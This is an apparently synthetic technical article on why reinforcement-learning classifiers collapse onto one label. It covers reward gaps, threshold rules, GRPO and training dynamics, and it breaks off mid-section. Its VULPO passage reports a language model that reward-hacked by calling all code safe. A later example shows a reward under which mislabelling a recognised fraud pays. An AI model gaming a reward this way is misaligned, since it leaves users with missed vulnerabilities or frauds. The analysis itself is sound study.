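# Reward asymmetry and majority-class exploitation in reinforcement-learning classifiers

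## Classification as a reinforcement-learning task

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as fraudulent or legitimate for bank transfers, or vulnerable or safe for code. Developers train most classifiers with supervised learning, in which an algorithm compares the classifier's output with the correct label and adjusts the classifier to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning uses a coarser signal. The classifier picks a label and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes answers that brought a high reward more likely. Developers also use these methods to train game-playing programs and, more recently, language models.

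A classifier trained by reward can end up giving nearly every input the same label, often that of the most frequent class. If one transfer in a hundred is fraudulent, a fraud detector that flags nothing is still right 99% of the time. Whether training fails this way depends on the reward for each outcome, the share of each class in the data, and the algorithm that uses rewards to update the classifier.

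### From labelled examples to rewards

Turning a labelled dataset into a reinforcement-learning task mostly means renaming its parts. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) treats the example as the state and the label as the action. The model becomes the policy, the rule by which an agent chooses an action. The policy is usually probabilistic, and π(a | x) is the probability that it gives label a to input x. After the policy selects a label, the training program looks up the true class y and gives a reward R(a, y).

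Take two classes and write 1 for the positive class, the one to be detected, and 0 for the negative class. The reward function then consists of four numbers, and two differences between them carry most of the information:

G1 = R(1, 1) − R(0, 1)

G0 = R(0, 0) − R(1, 0)

G1, the reward gap of the positive class, is how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one when the example is positive. G0 is the same gap for negative examples. In the simplest design, a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so both gaps equal 2. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of language models that search code for vulnerabilities, uses this design as its baseline. A reward is asymmetric when the gaps differ, or when the full reward is easier to earn on one class than on the other.

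In the one-step form of the task, everything ends after a single answer. The program draws an example, the policy gives a label, the reward arrives, and the next example has no connection with the last. The policy's score is its average reward,

J(π) = average over examples of Σₐ π(a | x) R(a, y).

If the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for an incorrect one, the expected reward J is the average probability the policy assigns to the correct label. *Planning to Learn* (Osband, 2026) calls this expected accuracy.

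Researchers call such a one-step task a contextual bandit. In its strict version, the learner is told only whether the label it chose was right and is never shown the true label. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025) names this as the key difference from ordinary classification. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) sets up handwritten-digit recognition this way, with a policy that guesses a digit from 0 to 9 and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A reward of 0 for the guess "7" leaves nine possible digits. With two classes the restriction matters little, because if one label is wrong, the other must be right. Missing labels therefore don't explain a two-class learner's failures.

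*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification* (Lin, Chen and Qi, 2019) instead treats a sequence of training examples as an episode. The agent labels the examples in shuffled order, receives a reward for each label, and tries to maximize the discounted sum of these rewards over the episode. On the rare class, the reward is +1 for a correct label and −1 for an incorrect one. On the common class, the rewards are +λ and −λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. If the rare class is the positive one, the gaps between the rewards for correct and incorrect labels are G1 = 2 and G0 = 2λ.

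The agent's label does not affect which example comes next, but it can end the episode. Lin and colleagues end the episode as soon as the agent misses an example of the rare class, so the agent gets no reward from the remaining examples. When the base rate b (the share of positive examples) is 1%, a policy that always answers "negative" ends the episode after about 100 examples on average. A miss can therefore lower the total reward by more than its entry in the reward table.

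### Why train a classifier by reward

When the correct labels are available, supervised learning is the obvious choice, and using reinforcement learning needs a justification. Osband compared the two after removing the usual difficulties of reinforcement learning by summing over all labels instead of sampling one. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, an image network reached 4.2% accuracy when trained for expected accuracy and 62% when trained with cross-entropy, the standard supervised loss. Both runs used the same learning rate, so separate tuning might narrow the gap, but Osband also gives a reason to expect one. If p is the probability that the policy places on the correct label, the reward-based update weights an example by p(1 − p), while cross-entropy weights it by 1 − p. At p = 0.01 these weights are about 0.01 and 0.99, so examples that the policy gets badly wrong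 have little effect on the policy when it learns from reward.

One reason to use reinforcement learning for classification is that the objective may have no usable gradient. Supervised training relies on how a tiny change in the network would change the loss. Such a change usually leaves the number of right answers the same, so the gradient of that number is zero almost everywhere. Reinforcement learning needs only samples of the reward, not a formula for it. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of a computer program's speed, which can be measured but not differentiated. This argument is weaker for plain accuracy, where cross-entropy is a good substitute, than for rewards that judge something other than the label. *From SFT to RL* also tests a reward for the quality of the vulnerability analysis, with a second language model as judge. The judge checks whether the analysis names the right type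 of weakness and points to the right lines of code, and there is no differentiable formula for that verdict.

Another reason to treat classification as reinforcement learning, and probably the more important one in recent work, is to train language models that reason before they answer. Such a model writes out an argument and ends with a label. The dataset contains the label but usually no example argument to imitate. Reinforcement learning can reward the whole response based on its label, so it can train the reasoning without such examples. Strictly speaking, the action is then the entire response, and the probability of a label is the total probability of all responses that end in it.

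Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* for legal contracts, peer reviews and hospital discharge notes. They first trained a small language model to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, then continued with reinforcement learning. Compared with ordinary supervised training of the same small model on labels alone, this improved classification only slightly, by at most 0.022 in macro-F1 (a score between 0 and 1, defined below), and not at all on the peer reviews. The explanations improved much more, at least according to the language model that graded them. However, the supervised classifier could explain its labels only by highlighting parts of the input, so the comparison favors the model that writes sentences. Anyone who wants only the label has less reason to accept the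 risks of reward-based training.

### Q-learning, policy gradients and GRPO

Q-learning trains a network to estimate the reward Q(x, a) for assigning each possible label a to an input x. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the reward received. The agent chooses the label with the highest estimate, but during training it sometimes picks a random label to gather evidence about labels that currently have low estimates. In the episode form, the estimate must also include future rewards, so the training target is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best label on the next example.

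Q-learning can work well for classification. Jaeger and Geiger trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with reward 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. It reached 95.4% accuracy, compared with 95.1% using cross-entropy. Because the labels were known, the network could learn the reward of all ten answers from every picture. Jaeger and Geiger warn that the method can struggle with many more classes. A Q-network gives every input the same label when its estimate for that label is always the highest, however small the margin.

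Policy-gradient methods adjust the label probabilities directly instead of predicting rewards. The policy samples a label and receives a reward, and the algorithm then raises or lowers that label's probability. To choose the direction, most versions subtract a baseline from the reward. The baseline is a reference value for the policy's expected reward on that input, and the difference is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the sampled label more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude produces a larger change. Because the probabilities of all labels add up to one, raising one label's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

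The baseline has to come from somewhere. PPO, an older policy-gradient algorithm common in language-model training, learns it with a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, to avoid that expense. GRPO samples several answers to the same input and takes their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

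Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r stands for the rewards of the whole group and std for their standard deviation. Every token of the answer receives the same advantage. The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalises drift away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

Suppose the input is a vulnerable function and the model writes eight answers. Two conclude "vulnerable" and earn +1, and six conclude "safe" and earn −1. The mean reward is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5. Each reward squared is 1, so the variance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.5/0.87, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.5/0.87, or about −0.58. The update therefore pushes strongly towards each right answer and weakly away from each wrong one. Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight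 when they compute the variance, which changes the advantages to about +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.

If all eight answers agree on the label, they earn the same reward, so the numerator is zero for each and the group contributes nothing. A small constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero. This happens often in classification. Before reinforcement learning, Zhou and colleagues sampled eight answers for each training example in their peer-review data. All eight were right on 69.5% of the examples and wrong on 8.6%, leaving 21.9% that GRPO could learn from.

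Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of asymmetric rewards. If the rewards in the example above were +10 and −10 instead of +1 and −1, the distance from the mean and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold, and the advantages would stay at +1.73 and −0.58. All eight answers concern one input with one true class, so only the reward gap for that class applies, and the division cancels it. Making the rewards and penalties ten times as large for vulnerable code as for safe code therefore changes almost nothing under this formula, as long as each answer is simply right or wrong. Without the division, the gap affects the advantages again. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a proposal to drop the division for a different reason: it favours questions on which the answers hardly vary. The same source notes that questions with only a few right answers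 among many wrong ones then count for less, although the model may have the most to learn from them.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of all examples that the classifier labels correctly. The recall of a class is the share of that class's members that the classifier labels correctly. The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score* in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, defines balanced accuracy as the average of the recalls of all classes, so a class with a hundred members counts as much as a class with ten thousand.

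Macro-F1 also averages over classes but accounts for false positives more directly. For one class, let TP be the number of its members the classifier labels correctly, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of examples from other classes it assigns to the class. The F1 score of the class is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores.

In a dataset of 10,000 examples with a base rate of 1%, 100 are positive and 9,900 are negative. A policy that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 99%. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, because its recall is 100% on the negative class and 0% on the positive class. The table compares this policy with one that always answers "positive" and with a hypothetical detector that finds 80 of the 100 positives but raises 300 false alarms.

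| Policy | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | 99.0% | 50.0% | 0.497 |
| Always positive | 1.0% | 50.0% | 0.010 |
| Detector: 80 found, 300 false alarms | 96.8% | 88.5% | 0.658 |

Most people with a fraud problem would prefer the detector, even though it is less accurate than the policy that detects nothing. The detector also gets a lower average reward when the reward is +1 for a correct classification and −1 for an incorrect one, because that average equals twice the accuracy minus one.

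A policy that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, but a policy that flips a coin for every input also scores 50% on average. Telling them apart requires knowing how often the classifier gives each label, which studies that report only summary scores do not show.

A designer can build balanced accuracy into the reward. In the one-step form, setting λ in Lin and colleagues' scheme to b/(1 − b), or 1/99 in the example, gives the two classes equal total weight, so the average reward rises and falls with balanced accuracy. Macro-F1 is harder to use because the F1 score of a class depends on counts over the whole dataset, and Jaeger and Geiger note that reinforcement learning needs an objective that can be computed for each example separately. A designer who cares about macro-F1 therefore has to train on a substitute.

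### Collapse onto one label

A constant policy gives every input the same label. A majority-class policy is a constant policy whose label is the most frequent class in the training data. A policy collapses when it moves towards a constant policy during training, even if it never becomes one. When Zhou and colleagues trained their model on hospital readmissions without balancing the classes in each batch, it ended up predicting readmission for 6% of patients, while the true rate was 22%.

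A classifier can also collapse onto one label when the classes are balanced. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find vulnerabilities in a dataset that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, so the two classes are equally frequent. In one run, the reward depended on naming the exact type of weakness. On repaired code the model only had to say that there was no vulnerability, while on vulnerable code it had to pick the right type from a long catalogue. Trained with GRPO, the model learned to call every function safe. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty, which would mean that the model favoured the label that earned reward more easily.

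They describe the result as reward hacking. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is behaviour that earns a high reward by meeting the literal objective without producing the result its designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar definition. Such behaviour presupposes a misspecified reward, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes as one that fails to match its designer's actual preferences. Whether a collapsed classifier fits the description depends largely on whether always giving the same answer earns more than any other policy available to it, or whether training merely stopped there.

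## When always giving one label earns the most reward

In the one-step task, a policy earns the highest average reward by giving each input the label with the higher expected reward. A constant policy is therefore best only if the same label has the higher expected reward for every input. This depends on the four rewards and on how much the inputs reveal about their class.

### The threshold rule

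Let p(x) be the posterior, the probability that input x is positive given everything the classifier can observe about it. The answer "positive" earns R(1, 1) with probability p(x) and R(1, 0) otherwise. The answer "negative" earns R(0, 1) with probability p(x) and R(0, 0) otherwise. Subtracting the second expected reward from the first leaves

p(x) G1 − (1 − p(x)) G0.

As long as both gaps are above zero, "positive" is the better answer exactly when

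p(x) > t, where t = G0 / (G0 + G1).

Always answering "negative" is therefore optimal if no input's posterior probability of being positive is above the threshold t, and always answering "positive" is optimal if no input's is below t. If a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1 for both classes, t is 1/2.

The average of p(x) over all inputs is the base rate b. If the inputs contain no information about the class, p(x) equals b for every input and some constant policy is optimal, whatever the rewards. More informative inputs spread the values of p(x) out around b, but the constant policy remains optimal until one of those values crosses t. With b = 1% and t = 1/2, crossing t takes a lot of information. A transfer with a 30% chance of being fraudulent is thirty times as likely to be fraudulent as the average transfer, but the best label for it is still "negative".

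The posterior depends on the classifier's input. Li and colleagues give an example from the Linux kernel, in which a function uses a text string without first checking that the program had enough memory to create it. The function's own code doesn't show that creating the string can fail. Given only that code, the small language model Qwen3-4B consistently labeled such cases safe, but it found the flaw when the prompt also included the code of the functions being called. With the shorter input, "safe" may well have had the higher expected reward.

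The threshold rule predates its use with rewards. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives it for classifiers whose errors have unequal costs. A cost is a negative reward, so G0 is the extra cost of a false alarm over a correct "negative", and G1 is the extra cost of a miss over a correct "positive". Under this rule, it can be right to act as if the less likely class were true. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment of s dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses s, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of s. The gaps are then G1 = 20 + s and G0 = 20 + 0.02s. The threshold is 0.40 for a $10 payment and 0.038 for a $1,000 payment. Approving everything could therefore be the best policy for small payments and a very bad one for large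 ones.

Some reward tables make a constant policy optimal whatever the data. Elkan notes that labelling everything positive is optimal if a false alarm earns at least as much as a correct "negative" and a detection earns more than a miss. A designer can produce such a table by accident, for instance by giving a reward of 1 for each fraud found and 0 for everything else. G0 is then zero, so t is also zero, and "negative" is never the better label for a transfer, however unlikely fraud is.

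The threshold depends only on the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers in each class. Multiplying all four rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes no decision. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that decisions also stay the same if one number is added to both rewards for positive examples and a different number to both rewards for negative examples. For example, rewards of 1 and 0 for right and wrong answers on negative examples lead to the same decisions as rewards of −4 and −5.

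The cost table for a well-known set of German loan applications assigns 5 to approving a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. The objection is sound as accounting, and subtracting 1 from both entries for customers who would have repaid fixes the problem by making both refusals cost 0. The differences between approving and refusing remain 5 for customers who default and 1 for those who repay, so under either table the bank should refuse when the probability of default exceeds 1/6. Shifts of this kind are harmless only if the answer doesn't affect how many more examples follow.

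### When a detector beats "always negative"

Take an imperfect detector that flags a share TPR of the positive examples (its true-positive rate, or recall of the positive class) and a share FPR of the negative ones (its false-positive rate). Compared with always answering "negative", it gains G1 on each positive it flags and loses G0 on each false alarm:

J(detector) = J(always negative) + b · TPR · G1 − (1 − b) · FPR · G0.

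It comes out ahead if

TPR / FPR > (1 − b) G0 / (b G1).

Suppose 1% of transfers are fraudulent and the rewards are +1 and −1. The detector flags 80% of the fraudulent transfers and 5% of the legitimate ones. Always answering "negative" earns 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 per transfer. The detector gains 0.016 on the frauds it finds and loses 0.099 on false alarms, which leaves 0.897. Its ratio of true-positive to false-positive rate is 16, and it would need more than 99. (The rates are invented, and the rewards are arithmetic from the formula.)

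In 10,000 transfers, the detector finds 80 frauds and raises 495 false alarms, so only 14% of its alarms are right. With equal gaps, each false alarm cancels the reward gained from one detection, so the detector earns less than "always negative". In general, a detector earns more than "always negative" when its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, exceeds t.

In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett plot the same comparison with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. "Always negative" sits at (0, 0) and "always positive" at (1, 1). Classifiers with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope (1 − b)G0 / (bG1). To beat "always negative", a detector has to lie above the line of that slope through (0, 0). With five negatives per positive and equal gaps, the slope is 5. If the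 gap for a miss is 25 times the gap for a false alarm, the slope drops to 1/5. Provost and Fawcett write that imbalances of around 100 to 1 are common in fraud detection and that some applications exceed a million to 1. At a million to 1 with equal gaps, even a detector that misses nothing has to raise less than one false alarm per million negatives.

Even when "always negative" earns more reward than following a detector, another policy using the same information may do better still. If the classifier sees only whether the alarm went off, the posterior probability of a positive is 80/575, or 0.139, after an alarm and 20/9,425, or about 0.002, without one. Both are below 1/2, so always answering "negative" is optimal. If the alarm comes from a numerical score, however, the classifier could answer "positive" only at the highest scores, where that probability may exceed 1/2.

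Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, calculated how much such a cautious policy can gain. They modelled the scores of each class as a bell curve and placed the curves so that the best possible classifier errs on 10% of examples when the classes are balanced, which is 80% fewer errors than a constant policy makes. The reduction falls to half when one class outnumbers the other by 10 to 1, and to about a quarter at 50 to 1. Extending the calculation to 99 to 1 gives about a fifth. The best policy at that ratio flags roughly 30% of the positives and 0.1% of the negatives, and with rewards of +1 and −1 it earns 0.984. Always answering "negative" earns 0.98, so it isn't optimal in this model, but it comes very close.

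With bell curves, some scores are always extreme enough to justify an alarm, however rare the positive class. Drummond and Holte also used double-exponential curves, which have a sharper peak and fatter tails. Under these, even an extreme score is only a fixed number of times more likely for a positive example than for a negative one, so no score justifies an alarm once positives are rare enough. In a task where the best classifier had a 20% error rate on balanced classes, it did no better than the constant policy once the imbalance reached about 8 to 1. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes the best possible use of the score.

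Classifiers trained by other methods can also end up always giving one label. Elkan notes that when all classes but one are rare, C4.5, a program that learns decision trees from labelled examples, often prunes its tree to a single node that gives every example the common label. Ling and Sheng call predicting everything negative "often the right thing to do" on a highly imbalanced dataset, provided that the goal is accuracy and the classes are as imbalanced in use as in training. On that view, a fraud team whose detector flags nothing should first check whether accuracy was the right goal.

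### Scaling the rewards, and scaling them too far

To catch more fraud, a designer can scale down the rewards on legitimate transfers by Lin and colleagues' factor λ, which lowers the threshold to λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1/99, the threshold is 0.01, equal to the base rate. Always answering "negative" then earns 0, while the detector from the example earns 0.015. At this λ, any detector whose true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate earns more than always answering "negative", and the example detector's true-positive rate is 16 times its false-positive rate.

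Reducing λ further eventually favours the opposite constant policy. The table gives the average reward per transfer, calculated from the formulas above, for three values of λ.

| Policy | λ = 1 | λ = 1/99 | λ = 1/990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | 0.98 | 0 | −0.009 |
| Detector (80% and 5%) | 0.897 | 0.015 | 0.0069 |
| Always positive | −0.98 | 0 | 0.009 |

At λ = 1/990 the threshold is about 0.001. Even a transfer that raises no alarm has a 0.002 chance of being fraudulent, so every transfer is above the threshold and "always positive" earns the most reward. With this alarm as the only evidence, following it is optimal for λ between about 0.002 and 0.16, a wide enough range that the designer doesn't need to set λ to exactly 1/99. The range narrows as the evidence gets weaker, and shrinks to 1/99 when the alarm is worthless.

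Changing the mix of training examples has the same effect on the best policy as changing the rewards. Ling and Sheng call class frequencies and costs interchangeable. Elkan shows that multiplying the number of negative examples by t/(1 − t) makes a learner with a threshold of 1/2 behave as if its threshold were t. For t = 0.01 the factor is 1/99, which leaves as many negatives as positives. Training on balanced data with rewards of +1 and −1 therefore has the same best policy as training on the original data with λ = 1/99. In the balanced data, the chance of fraud given an alarm is 94%. After deployment, fraud is rare again and the chance falls to 14%, but the policy still labels these cases positive. Balancing the data also works for GRPO, even though GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely cancels λ.

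Either correction increases both detections and false alarms. In the example, investigators would have to check 575 transfers to find 80 frauds. In *Learning to Live With False Alarms*, Drummond and Holte conclude that where rare events are costly, users have to tolerate many false alarms, even if they dislike them. Another option is to predict a broader event. In *Severe Class Imbalance*, Drummond and Holte suggest predicting whether a train car will have a wheel failure rather than which wheel will fail. This makes positive examples less rare and keeps most of the prediction's value.

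### When a positive answer must also name the type

Always giving one label can be optimal on balanced data too, for example when the model is rewarded for naming the type of weakness, as Li and colleagues' model was when it collapsed. *From SFT to RL* specifies such a reward. The types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a hierarchical catalogue of software flaws. The model earns +1 if the type it names is a direct parent or child of the recorded type, and −1 otherwise.

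The threshold rule gives the size of the effect. Let q be the probability that the model names an acceptable type when it correctly answers "vulnerable". On vulnerable code, that answer now earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, while "safe" still earns −1. G1 falls from 2 to 2q. On repaired code, "safe" earns +1 and "vulnerable" earns −1, so G0 is still 2. The threshold becomes

t = 2 / (2 + 2q) = 1 / (1 + q).

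A model that names the right type 30% of the time (q = 0.3) should answer "vulnerable" only if it is at least 77% sure that the code is vulnerable. If q varies from function to function, so does the threshold, and a flaw of an obscure type has to be more obvious than a buffer overflow before reporting it increases the expected reward.

Suppose a model flags 60% of vulnerable functions and 30% of repaired ones, so that 65% of its labels are right. With a reward for the label alone, it earns an average of 0.30 per function, while labeling everything safe earns 0. With the typed reward, labeling everything safe still earns 0, but the model earns −0.12 if it names the right type for only 30% of the vulnerable functions it flags (q = 0.3). It earns more than labeling everything safe only when q is above 0.5.

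Calling everything safe was plausibly the best policy the model could have learned in Li and colleagues' experiment. Each vulnerable function had a repaired twin, and a model that can't tell the two apart has a posterior near 1/2 for both, well below 0.77. A more capable model that could identify at least some vulnerabilities with confidence, and name them, would have earned more by reporting those. The collapse alone doesn't show which situation the model was in, because training can also reach "always safe" when a better policy is available.

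Multiplying the rewards on vulnerable code by a weight w changes the threshold to 1/(1 + wq), which returns to 1/2 when w = 1/q. Li and colleagues use a similar weight in their training method and write that its best value depends on the task's difficulty and the model's initial bias. The formula implies that the weight should also change during training. A weight of 3.3 is about right for q = 0.3, but if the model improves to q = 0.6, the same weight lowers the threshold to about 1/3, and the reward favors reporting too many vulnerabilities.

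When *From SFT to RL* evaluates models by weakness type, it accepts an answer that names a weakness in a repaired function other than the one repaired, since the function may contain unrecorded flaws. Used as a reward, this rule would also shrink G0. If the model named the repaired flaw with the same probability q, the threshold would return to 1/2. But a model that reported the same far-fetched weakness in every function would earn exactly as much as one that never reported anything, because it would be wrong on all the vulnerable code and right on all the repaired code.

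### When a missed positive ends the episode

So far each answer has affected only its own reward. In the episode form used by Lin and colleagues, missing a rare example also costs the agent all later rewards. Let V be the expected total of future rewards, counted from the next example, with each later reward discounted by a factor γ per step. Finding a positive example earns R(1, 1) + γV, while missing it earns R(0, 1) and nothing more. The gap for positive examples grows to G1 + γV. On negative examples the episode continues after either answer, so G0 stays as it was, and the threshold becomes

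t = G0 / (G0 + G1 + γV).

This treats successive examples as independent draws, which is close enough for a large shuffled dataset.

In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the extra term γV hardly matters because they set γ to 0.1. With b = 1% and λ = 1/99, even a perfect classifier earns only 0.02 per example, so γV is about 0.002, compared with a G1 of 2. They attribute the rule's benefit to its effect on the training data. Q-learning reuses stored examples, and stopping after a miss makes the common class less dominant among them.

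With more weight on the future, the rule can change which policy is best. Take the 1% fraud example again, with rewards of +1 and −1 for both classes and γ = 0.99. Always answering "negative" earns 0.98 per transfer and survives each one with probability 0.99, so its expected total is 0.98 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 49. The detector earns only 0.897 per transfer but survives with probability 0.998, because it misses just a fifth of the frauds. Its total is about 75. The same reward table that favoured the constant policy in the one-step task now favours the detector, and the threshold has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.026. (These totals are again arithmetic, as are those in the next example.)

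The extra term can also discourage detection, because V may be negative. Suppose a right answer earns 0 and a wrong one −1, and we subtract 0.05 from each reward for computing time. In the one-step task the deduction makes no difference, since it lowers all four rewards equally. In the episode task it makes the reward for every further example negative, even when the answer is right, and missing a fraud stops these losses by ending the episode.

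Suppose further that the classifier can identify every fraud with certainty. If it always answers correctly, it loses 0.05 per transfer indefinitely, for a discounted total of −5. If it calls every transfer legitimate, it loses the same amount per transfer plus 1 at the first fraud, which ends the episode. Its expected total is then −0.06 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about −3.0, so "always negative" earns more than perfect classification. The gap for positive examples, G1 + γV, has become negative, which means the agent earns more by mislabelling a fraud it has recognised. Any per-answer penalty above about 0.01 causes this. A designer could easily mistake the resulting policy for a failure to learn what fraud looks like.

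### Paying for a probability instead of a label

All the constant optima in the one-step task have a common source. A label can only report which side of t the posterior lies on, so whenever all posteriors lie on the same side, their differences have no effect on the best answer. A designer can avoid this by asking for a probability and paying for its accuracy. The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the reported probability r and the outcome y, which is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Using its negative as the reward gives an expected reward of

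−p(x)(1 − r)² − (1 − p(x)) r² = −(r − p(x))² − p(x)(1 − p(x)).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero when r = p(x), so the best report is the posterior.

The best constant report is the base rate b, which earns −b(1 − b) on average. Reporting the posterior earns more by exactly the variance of p(x), the average squared distance between the posterior and b. A constant report is therefore optimal only if the posterior never varies, that is, if the inputs carry no information about the class. In the fraud example with the single alarm, reporting 0.139 after an alarm and 0.002 otherwise earns about −0.0089, while always reporting 0.01 earns −0.0099. Using the alarm now increases the average reward, although it was useless to a classifier rewarded with +1 and −1 for labels. The difference is only 0.001, so the optimum may be hard to find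 in training.

The squaring is essential. If the reward were r on a positive example and 1 − r on a negative one, the expected reward would be linear in r, and the best report would be 1 whenever p(x) exceeds 1/2 and 0 whenever it falls below. A policy that samples a label and earns 1 if it is right has the same expected reward, with its probability of answering "positive" in place of r. Maximizing accuracy therefore pushes the policy's probabilities towards 0 and 1, and they stop being usable as estimates of p(x).

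A reported probability also lets the designer choose the threshold later. For supervised learning, Elkan recommends estimating the probabilities from the data as they are, then using the costs to compute each decision. If the cost of a missed fraud later doubles, the bank can change t without retraining the classifier. A classifier trained to output only labels would have to be retrained with a new reward table.

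## How training can reach a constant policy that is not the best one

The threshold rule gives the label with the higher expected reward for each input, but training doesn't apply this rule. It changes the policy in small steps, and the size of each step depends on how likely the policy already makes each label. The policy can therefore shift towards giving every input the same label before it has learned to distinguish between inputs. The training signal may then be too weak to change the policy, even if a much better one exists.

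The formulas below are original derivations for a simplified learner, except for results credited to named papers. This learner takes small steps along the average gradient, with no penalty for leaving the reference model and no clipping of large updates.

### The drift of a policy that ignores its input

A policy that ignores its input answers "positive" with the same probability s for every input. Neural networks usually represent this probability through its log-odds, z = log(s/(1 − s)), which is 0 at s = 0.5 and about −4.6 at s = 0.01. A policy-gradient step changes z, which changes s.

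Raising s slightly increases the expected reward on positive examples in proportion to G1 and reduces it on negative examples in proportion to G0. Weighted by how often each class occurs, the net effect is bG1 − (1 − b)G0. A small change in z changes s by s(1 − s) times as much, so

drift of z = s(1 − s) [b G1 − (1 − b) G0].

The bracket is the average reward of "always positive" minus that of "always negative". With 1% fraud and rewards of +1 and −1, it equals 0.02 − 1.98 = −1.96, so the policy moves towards "negative" from any starting point. If the inputs carry no information about fraud, "always negative" is the best policy. If they do, the formula still describes early training, when the policy hasn't yet learned to use that information.

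Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for any number of possible answers. If the policy gives answers i and j with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, then log(pᵢ/pⱼ) changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where aᵢ is the reward for answer i minus the policy's current average reward. For two labels with probabilities s and 1 − s, this rate is 2s(1 − s) times the difference between their average rewards. The factor of 2 appears because their policy has a separate adjustable score for each label.

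According to the paper's abstract, the log-ratio changes linearly with the reward difference, so the ratio diverges exponentially. For two labels, this leaves out the factor s(1 − s), which shrinks as one label's probability approaches 1. With that factor included, the odds in favour of that label grow only in proportion to training time.

Sinha and colleagues also argue that a policy collapses onto one answer even when several are equally good, because more frequent answers get larger updates. This requires a third, worse answer, which gives the good ones a positive advantage. With only two labels and equal average rewards, both advantages are zero, so the more frequent label is not favoured. On balanced data with equal reward gaps, s therefore has no systematic drift, although sampling noise can move it.

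### Why the shared bias moves before the features

Suppose one feature of a transfer equals 1 if the transfer is fraudulent and 0 if it is legitimate. Let the log-odds of answering "positive" be c + w × feature, where c is a bias shared by all inputs and w is the weight on the feature. A large w and a negative c give a perfect classifier, which earns a reward of 1 per transfer, while always answering "negative" earns 0.98 on average.

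If training starts at c = w = 0, every transfer affects c, but only frauds affect w. With 1% fraud and rewards of +1 and −1, c initially falls at a rate of 0.49 while w rises at 0.005, so the bias moves 98 times as fast as the weight. By the time the policy flags 1% of legitimate transfers, it flags only about 1.05% of frauds. By then s(1 − s) is small for both classes, so w also changes more slowly.

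In this model, the probability of flagging a fraud falls below 10⁻³⁸ before the growing weight overtakes the falling bias. Training would still reach the perfect detector in principle, but no real run would last long enough.

The outcome depends heavily on the scale of the feature. If the feature equalled 10 for frauds instead of 1, the probability of flagging a fraud would rise from the first step. A pretrained model may therefore avoid the collapse if it already strongly represents the difference between the classes. A network trained from scratch is worse off than the model in the example, because it has to learn the feature before it can put weight on it.

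Supervised networks also tend to learn a constant answer first. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. These networks learn the patterns in their data in order of strength, and a bias term strengthens the pattern that all examples share. Rubruck and colleagues prove that a network with bias terms first moves towards the single output with the lowest average error. They observed the same stage in image networks and in people who learned a similar task over three days. This stage can also appear without bias terms if the inputs resemble one another.

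In supervised learning this stage passes. With cross-entropy, the best constant output is the base rate, so the network settles for a while near s = 0.01. There, missed frauds keep almost their full weight in the update, as in Osband's comparison, and the network goes on to learn what distinguishes frauds. With expected reward, the best constant is s = 0, and missed frauds lose their weight as the policy approaches it. The early preference for a constant is thus common to both kinds of training, but under policy gradients the constant is also a place where learning nearly stops. (Rubruck and colleagues didn't train by reward, so this comparison is an inference from the formulas.)

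### Slow recovery from a nearly constant policy

Suppose the developers notice the collapse and rebalance the data or change the rewards so that the drift points towards "positive". At s = 0.01, the policy's log-odds then move about 25 times more slowly than at s = 0.5, because the factor s(1 − s) is 0.0099 rather than 0.25.

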